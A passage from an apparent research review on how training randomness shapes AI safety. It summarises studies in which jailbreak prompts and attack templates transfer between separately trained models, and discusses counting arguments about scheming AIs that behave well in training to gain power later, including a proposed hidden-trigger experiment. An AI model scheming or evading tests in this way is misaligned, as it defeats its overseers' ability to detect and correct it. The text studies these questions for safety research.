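A difference between two models may also stay hidden until someone trains them further. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained OLMo-2 model with a billion weights. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its earlier pretraining. One copy trained on general web text, for example, and another on safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies.

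All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, including refusals. Afterwards they behaved almost alike. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the web-text copy refused 89.5% and the safety-text copy 88.2%.

Lu and colleagues next gave both copies preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, using data about general helpfulness. The web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. In a separate experiment, they started from the copies as they were before preference training and used reinforcement learning to teach them to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text copy's by 6.1. *The Grokked Illusion*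 described a similar result in small networks that had equal test accuracy but reacted differently to new data.

Most of the protection disappeared when Lu and colleagues put ordinary web text after the safety text. The protection also shrank as the final stretch of safety text became a smaller part of pretraining, from 9.1 points at 1% to 3.0 at 0.1% and about 0.5 at 0.01%. The retained refusal also had a downside, because the safety-text copy refused more harmless requests.

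The last 500 million tokens of training differed between these copies, so they are not distinct solutions to the same data. The experiment shows that a short part of a model's training can affect its later behaviour without showing up in the usual tests. It leaves open how much two models trained on identical data would differ by chance.

### Repeating the whole of pretraining

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with *base models*, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned, from an open collection called DataDecide. The collection covers 25 data recipes, each a different choice of text sources, filters and mixtures. For each recipe, it has three models with a billion weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens with different seeds. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data.

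Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same safety training. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on a public mixture, Tülu 3, that contains safety examples, followed by preference training. They did this twice for each base model, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Any two of them stand in one of three relations:

- *Twins* share a base model and differ only in the seed of their safety training.
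- *Same-recipe pairs* come from two pretraining runs on the same data.
- *Cross-recipe pairs* come from pretraining runs on different data.

The test set has 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks. Of these, 1,212 each place one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 attack templates. The other 2,000 come from the evaluation set of WildJailbreak, whose training set is part of the safety data. The researchers removed test prompts that overlapped heavily with the training data, but many of the remaining prompts still resemble it, so the test is only partly off-distribution.

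Each model answered every prompt 20 times, giving about 9.6 million responses in total. Another language model, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or non-refusal. After discarding incoherent responses, Chang and colleagues computed each model's non-refusal rate on each prompt. They call the list of these rates the model's *vulnerability profile*.

### Correcting for chance in the responses

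If a model refuses a prompt half the time, its refusal rate measured over 20 responses has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped on 19.4% of prompts at a decoding temperature of 1, the setting that Chang and colleagues used. Even two identical models would therefore have somewhat different measured profiles.

This noise increases the variance of each profile. It does not change the covariance between two profiles on average, because the noise in one model's responses is independent of the noise in the other's. The measured correlation r is therefore too low, and a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 corrects it:

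corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

Here ρ_a and ρ_b are the *reliabilities* of the two profiles, the share of each one's variance that is not noise. To estimate a reliability, Chang and colleagues split a model's 20 responses per prompt into two sets of 10, computed a profile from each set, and correlated the two. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full profile is

ρ = 2h / (1 + h).

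For example, h = 0.896, which is typical of the models checked, gives ρ = 0.945. The measured correlation between twins from one recipe averaged 0.930, and dividing by 0.945 gives 0.984. For same-recipe pairs, the same division raises the correlation from 0.767 to 0.81.

A further experiment supports the correction. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of twelve models with the same base models and order of examples, changing only how the software divided the work among processors. The original and repeated models had a measured correlation of 0.945 and a corrected correlation of 0.9999. The method could not distinguish them, so the small shortfall from 1 in the corrected correlation between twins is probably real.

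### Which prompts a model fails on

Twins had nearly identical profiles. A new pretraining run changed the profile considerably, and new data on top of that changed it only a little more:

| | Twins | Same recipe | Different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Chance that a prompt which nearly always works on one model also nearly always works on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
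| Success of one model's most effective prompts on the other, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Chance that a template's lead of 10 to 20 points on one model is reversed on the other | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

"Nearly always" means at least nine times in ten, and the most effective prompts are the top tenth for the first model.

Based on the squared correlations, one model's profile accounts for about 97% of the variance in its twin's profile, 66% in that of a model from another run on the same data, and 61% when the data differs too. The correlation is 0.173 lower when the models come from different pretraining runs, and a further 0.032 lower when their recipes also differ. The drop between runs appeared in every recipe, ranging from 0.145 to 0.209. Chang and colleagues also tested models with 150 million and 300 million weights on one recipe and found drops of 0.204 and 0.211.

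A model's most effective jailbreaks still worked 93% as often on a model from another run (third row of the table), so an attacker who already has strong prompts for one model would lose little by using them on the other. The separate runs differ more in how the 91 attack templates rank by success. The most successful template was the same for 67% of twins but only 27% of same-recipe pairs. Each template appears in only 5 to 24 prompts, so the top template often differs even between twins.

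Much of the agreement between unrelated models comes from prompts that are easy or hard for all of them. Chang and colleagues removed part of this agreement by estimating, for each model, how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse. They then compared the remainder, which reflects how particular templates and requests combine. On those 1,212 prompts, the advantage of twins over same-recipe pairs rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Twins therefore share patterns of failure on particular combinations of template and request, which a general ranking of attacks would miss.

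These patterns are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, the researchers took one twin's profile and matched it to the closest profile among the other twins. They found the right run every time using all the prompts, and 98% of the time using only 50 random ones. Identifying the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run was harder, and they got 24 out of 50 right.

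The twins agreed closely, but 100 fine-tuned copies of one BERT model varied widely on HANS. Each BERT copy also had a newly initialized classifier, whereas the safety training here added no new weights. Because the tasks and amounts of fine-tuning data also differed, the two results do not establish whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more in general.

### How often a model fails

The correlation between two models' profiles doesn't measure the difference in their overall failure rates. If one model fails half as often as another on every prompt, their profiles have a correlation of 1.

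The data recipe matters much more for the overall non-refusal rate than for the pattern. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's non-refusal rate over all the jailbreak prompts, adjusted it for errors by the judge, and split the variance between models by source. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, so it is uncertain whether the recipe matters more than the pretraining run.

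The safety-training seed therefore noticeably changes how often a model fails, even though it barely changes which prompts are hardest to refuse. A similar pattern may explain the differences between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found, but their scores do not separate the two effects.

Chance also makes it hard to compare data recipes by testing one model from each. A single model's overall rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, and the recipes' averages have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the order of the two recipes was the reverse of the order based on their six-model averages. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduces the typical error to 2.0 points.

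### Running the same seed again

Twins share a pretraining run, and therefore a pretraining seed. To find out whether the shared run or the shared seed makes them alike, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with the same seed. The new runs started from the same weights as the original and used the same data in the same order.

They still did not produce the same network. Graphics processors can add up numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a separate test, two runs from this seed differed by a few millionths of the length of their weight vectors after the first step, and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the first rerun and the original was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds. Kwok and colleagues had found the same sensitivity in image classifiers.

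After safety training, models from the three runs that shared a seed had an average corrected correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.985 for twins and 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds. Sharing a seed therefore raised the correlation less than a fifth as much as sharing a run did.

Even that small advantage is uncertain. The 95% interval of 0.835 to 0.853 accounts for variation between prompts but not between pretraining runs. Pairs of runs with different seeds ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. On harmless prompts the order reversed, with 0.819 for runs that shared a seed and 0.851 for runs that did not.

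The researchers also trained two base models that combined the initial weights of one run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. With so few runs, they could have missed a modest effect, but nothing suggests that either factor determines which jailbreaks succeed. At this scale, a recorded seed is not enough to reproduce a model's particular weaknesses by retraining. Recovering them would also require fully deterministic computation or a saved copy of the weights.

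### Other safety data and human labels

To test whether the pattern was specific to the Tülu 3 safety examples, Chang and colleagues replaced them with the same number of examples from other public safety datasets and retrained the three base models of one recipe, with two seeds each. The advantage of twins over same-recipe pairs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models and seeds with the original safety data.

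The judge, WildGuard, often mislabelled refusals as non-refusals, which is a more serious concern. In a sample of 383 responses, it labelled 55% as non-refusals, while human readers labelled 30%. Correcting for these errors lowered the average non-refusal rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

An error that inflates every model's rate by the same factor leaves correlations unchanged. But twins tend to write nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistake on both and make their profiles look more alike than they are. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one or how WildGuard had judged it. Of the six possible pairs of these models, two were twins and four were same-recipe pairs.

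With three responses per prompt and no correction for noise, the human labels gave an average correlation of 0.635 for twins and 0.479 for same-recipe pairs, a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). WildGuard's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203. WildGuard's labeling therefore doesn't fully explain the higher correlation between twins, though it may exaggerate the difference. The interval for the exaggeration runs from −0.060 to 0.157, so it could be large.

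The labellers often disagreed about what counts as a refusal. One of them had also registered the study's predictions, and the final labels followed that person's view in about two thirds of the disagreements. Twins still had an advantage under each labeller's own labels (0.144 and 0.124).

The other main limit is model size. The largest models had a billion weights, far fewer than the chat models most people use, and all came from one family with similar safety training. Larger models might agree more because they learn the safety data better, or less because they have more ways to fit it. Testing this would take a lot of computing time. One billion-weight pretraining run took Chang and colleagues about 745 GPU-hours on H200s, and they cite ten 7-billion-weight runs that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on older A100s.

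### Training runs and posterior samples

The 150 models come from repeated training rather than posterior sampling, so the number that fail on a given prompt does not measure the volume or posterior probability of models that fail on it.

Chang and colleagues also did not select models for equal training loss. Models from different recipes have no common pretraining loss to match, since they trained on different text. Runs within a recipe have similar losses. For the recipe with the reruns, the three original models had an average loss of 2.655 nats per token on held-out text, and the two reruns from the same seed had losses of 2.649 and 2.652.

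Even differences this small could matter to a posterior. If the two reruns' training losses also differed by 0.003 nats per token, then over 100 billion tokens their posterior densities at a temperature of 1 would differ by a factor of about e^300,000,000. Both runs could therefore count as solutions under a tolerance of, say, 0.01 nats without being equally probable under the posterior.

Sampling also requires choosing a posterior. If the posterior covers only the safety fine-tuning data, a natural prior is a Gaussian around the base model. Models fine-tuned from the same base model would then share a posterior, but models from different pretraining runs would each have their own. Only a posterior that includes the pretraining data could contain all the runs of a recipe, and its barriers would be multiplied by the number of pretraining tokens.

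No published study seems to have sampled either kind of posterior and compared how the samples respond to harmful requests. The closest use of SGLD with safety data has a different purpose. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, want to protect companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, some of which may be harmful. Their method, the Bayesian Data Scheduler, gives each customer example i an adjustable number wᵢ that determines how much the example counts in training. It defines a joint posterior over these numbers and the model's weights θ, roughly

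posterior(θ, w) ∝ prior(θ, w) · exp(−Σ loss on safety examples − Σ s(wᵢ) · loss on customer example i),

where the function s converts wᵢ into the example's weight.

SGLD updates θ and w together. A harmful example conflicts with the safety examples, so a model that fits the safety examples has a high loss on it. The high loss pushes the example's weight wᵢ down, which reduces its influence on the next update of θ. SGLD uses its randomness to estimate which examples are safe to learn from.

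Hu and colleagues keep only the final θ as the customer's model. They don't compare it with other settings of θ, so the experiment doesn't show how refusal varies across the posterior.

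## Whether the number of solutions says anything about hidden misalignment

Researchers found the weaknesses of the models in the jailbreak experiments by sending them the right prompts. But a model could behave well on every test because it expects good behaviour to bring it influence later. Some researchers argue that training is likely to produce such a model because many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour. They treat the number of solutions of each kind as evidence of which kind training will find.

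### The counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a *schemer* if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. His example is a model that gets a reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of time over which training scores its behaviour. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It might want gold coins in this episode, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
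2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time would collect the coins if that helped it gain power later, and so would one that wants staples.
3. So, among models that earn high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that the model has goals, understands that it is in training, and would gain power by behaving well now. Carlsmith doubts that this strategy would always work, since training might keep changing the model's goals anyway.

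He is also unsure about the fourth step. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that is a poor guide to where Bob ate if he might prefer Mexican food. Training may likewise favour one kind of model, even if there are many more of the other kind. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have a million steps.

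A similar calculation works for the posterior. Odds of 2^100 to 1 in favor of schemers amount to 69 nats. If a schemer's extra planning raises its average loss by 0.001 nats, about 69,000 examples cancel those odds at T = 1. But if its outputs in training are exactly the same as a non-schemer's, its loss is the same too, and no amount of data cancels the odds. Whether data can cancel them therefore depends on whether scheming makes a model perform worse in training. Carlsmith thinks it probably does, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning.

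He gives more weight to what he calls a hazy version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out. Based on this and other arguments, he estimates a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans would be a schemer if it were trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks.

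### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. A network that generalizes has to give particular answers on new inputs, while one that overfits can give almost any answers. There are more ways to overfit than to generalize, so by that reasoning training should produce a network that overfits.

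One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. Practically none of these functions gets even half of the other sums right, yet the network did generalize. Judging by the number of functions, wider networks should also generalize worse, because they can represent more of them, but they usually generalize better.

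Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If they are just "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that an AI has a goal stored separately from the rest of its workings. In their view, it learns many habits suited to particular contexts, and a goal is at most a human summary of those habits. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

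The overfitting example shows that counting functions is a bad way to predict what training finds. It is weaker evidence against scheming, because an overfit network does badly on ordinary test data, while a schemer would do well on it. Networks also generalize less predictably when the training data doesn't determine the answer. For instance, most networks trained on the entries shared by two groups' tables followed neither group's rule on the remaining pairs.

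### What to count

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had earlier presented a version of the counting argument. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's post, he objects that one should count programs instead of functions. Many programs compute the same function, and a short program leaves more bits free to take any value.

In the addition example, suppose a program has 20,000 bits and every setting of those bits is equally likely. If a rule for addition takes 1,000 bits and the program ignores the rest, 2^19,000 settings add correctly. Storing the 992 training answers one by one takes about 14,200 bits, so at most 2^5,800 settings memorize the answers this way. Settings that add are therefore more common by a factor of at least 2^13,200, even though they all compute the same function. Counted by settings, most programs that fit the data generalize, which is consistent with the volume hypothesis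 for network weights.

This answers the overfitting objection but also removes the support for the third step of the counting argument. The number of goals one can name no longer matters much. If 1,000 different schemers each need 30 more bits than the intended model, together they are only about a millionth as common as it is.

People disagree about whether schemers need more bits. Almost any goal can lead to scheming, so a schemer's goal can be very simple. But Carlsmith points out that any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values anyway, so a simpler goal may save very few bits. A schemer also needs the machinery to plan and deceive. One commenter on the post replies that a very powerful AI would have those abilities in any case, so they should not count as extra bits for schemers. Belrose and Pope object to reasoning from an idealized distribution over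 programs at all, because neural networks look nothing like it.

Counting by volume and counting by description length are closely related. A region that occupies a share v of the prior takes about −log₂ v bits to specify, so a share of 2^−100 takes 100 bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) makes a related connection for neural networks by constructing a code whose excess length, with enough data, depends on the local learning coefficient. But if "simple" only means "takes few bits under this prior", it means the same as "probable", and calling schemers simple adds nothing to the claim that they are common. Carlsmith makes this point, as do Belrose and Pope.

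*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (May 2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the choice of what to count. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random, and 1/2 if one picks a random distance along a random radius. The phrase "random goal" is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify how the goal is picked.

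One commenter answers that only a tiny fraction of possible weight settings for a huge network would produce a friendly superintelligence. The post's author replies that few of the DNA sequences for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would give them legs, yet evolution readily produced legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the less the counting reflects how training works.

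For a neural network, the distribution of starting weights is at least a natural choice of prior. Sampling requires an explicit prior, so others can change it and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### When a less accurate solution is more probable

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers align models mainly by choosing training data, and that several solutions may fit the same data. It adds that even if only the intended behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss, training may produce a simpler solution that fits slightly worse.

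Their argument uses the trade-off between loss and the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory. Taking the negative logarithm of the earlier posterior formula gives a region's approximate *free energy*:

F = nL + λ log n.

The region with the lower free energy is more probable.

Suppose a shortcut has L = 0.105 and λ = 50, while the intended solution has L = 0.100 and λ = 150. Their free energies are:

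| Examples | Shortcut | Intended solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,511 | 2,382 | Shortcut |
| 100,000 | 11,076 | 11,727 | Shortcut |
| 248,500 | 26,714 | 26,714 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 105,691 | 102,072 | Intended solution |

The preference flips when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which here is 100/0.005 = 20,000, so n ≈ 248,500. At 100,000 examples, the shortcut is still favoured by a factor of e^651.

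The difference in loss may come from a few unusual cases. If the shortcut's loss is 5 nats higher on one example in 1,000, its average loss is 0.005 nats higher, as in the table. If such cases are ten times rarer, the preference flips at about 3 million examples, so making them more common in the training data can matter more than adding ordinary examples. If they never occur, the losses are equal and more data only strengthens the preference for the solution with the lower λ.

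A shortcut of this kind makes mistakes on some of the training data, so developers could in principle notice it, whereas a schemer need not make any mistakes on that data. The formula therefore gives no particular reason to expect scheming unless schemers also have lower coefficients, which nobody has measured.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not sample from the posterior. They cite work by Liam Carroll and others on small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, these networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to one with a higher coefficient that memorized the training tasks. This resembles the shift the formula predicts as n grows. But the simpler solution was the one that generalized, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as harm.

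They conclude that behavioural tests cannot provide enough assurance. They want a mathematical account of how patterns in the data shape the loss landscape and, through it, a model's internal structure. Researchers could then work out what a model has learned and choose data that produces the structure they want. They compare today's methods to early steam engineering, which relied on trial and error until fatal accidents at higher pressures made a theory of heat necessary.

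They consider the objections that trial and error may be enough and that the understanding they want may be out of reach. They think the second is quite plausible, and the results so far give it some support. Estimates of λ did not reliably identify which rule a small network had learned, and in a billion-weight model the estimates depended heavily on the sampler's settings.

### A research agenda on runs that end differently

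The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, includes this problem in its research agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that training runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions. Some networks memorize while others generalize, and some may become deceptive. It asks researchers to map these outcomes in a "phase diagram", like a chart of the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. It poses four questions:

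- Which measurable quantities distinguish the outcomes? It suggests the training loss and the local learning coefficient.
- Which training conditions, such as the scale of the initial weights or the order of the data, reliably lead to each outcome?
- Can developers track these quantities cheaply enough during large training runs to intervene early?
- Which interventions work, and is a change at a critical moment enough, or does training need continuous control?

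The agenda also includes the questions of how far behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on random initial weights, and whether changes in the local learning coefficient can predict changes in a model's honesty. For reinforcement learning, one aim is to find a "deceptive-goal indicator", a statistic that correlates with a model hiding a goal.

The experiments with groups and jailbreaks are early attempts at the first two questions, but neither gave a clear answer.

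### What a sampler could test

The free energy argument is the easiest to test. In a network small enough for nested sampling, researchers could measure L and λ for two known solutions, calculate where the posterior should switch from favouring one to favouring the other, and check whether it does. This would not show that the intended behaviour of a real language model is more complex than the shortcuts available to it.

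Testing the fourth step of the counting argument requires both posterior samples and repeated training runs. If each kind of solution's share of the posterior matches its share of training runs, volume helps predict what training finds. Mingard and colleagues found a close match with clean labels but not with noisy ones, so the answer may differ from task to task.

The third step is harder to test because someone has to recognize the schemers. In a small experiment, researchers could train networks on data that fits two rules, "always follow the instruction" and "follow it unless a certain marker appears", where the marker never appears in training. Showing the marker to each sampled network would then measure how much volume the conditional behaviour occupies. It would also bear on a claim by Belrose and Pope that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the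 input changes slightly, which should make a sudden switch to bad behaviour less likely. But a network that responds to a marker need not have a long-term goal or a plan.

With a capable model, the researchers would not know the marker, and a schemer would try to pass any test it recognized. If they drew 1,000 independent samples from the posterior and none misbehaved, they could say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.3% of the posterior misbehaves on those tests. If the tests expose only one schemer in ten, the upper limit on the share of schemers rises to about 3%, and if they expose none, there is no limit. Samples from chains stuck in a few basins would give a weaker result because they are not independent.

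Sampling cannot settle the second step, because whether behaving well in training would help a model gain power depends on how people train, monitor and deploy it, as well as on its weights.
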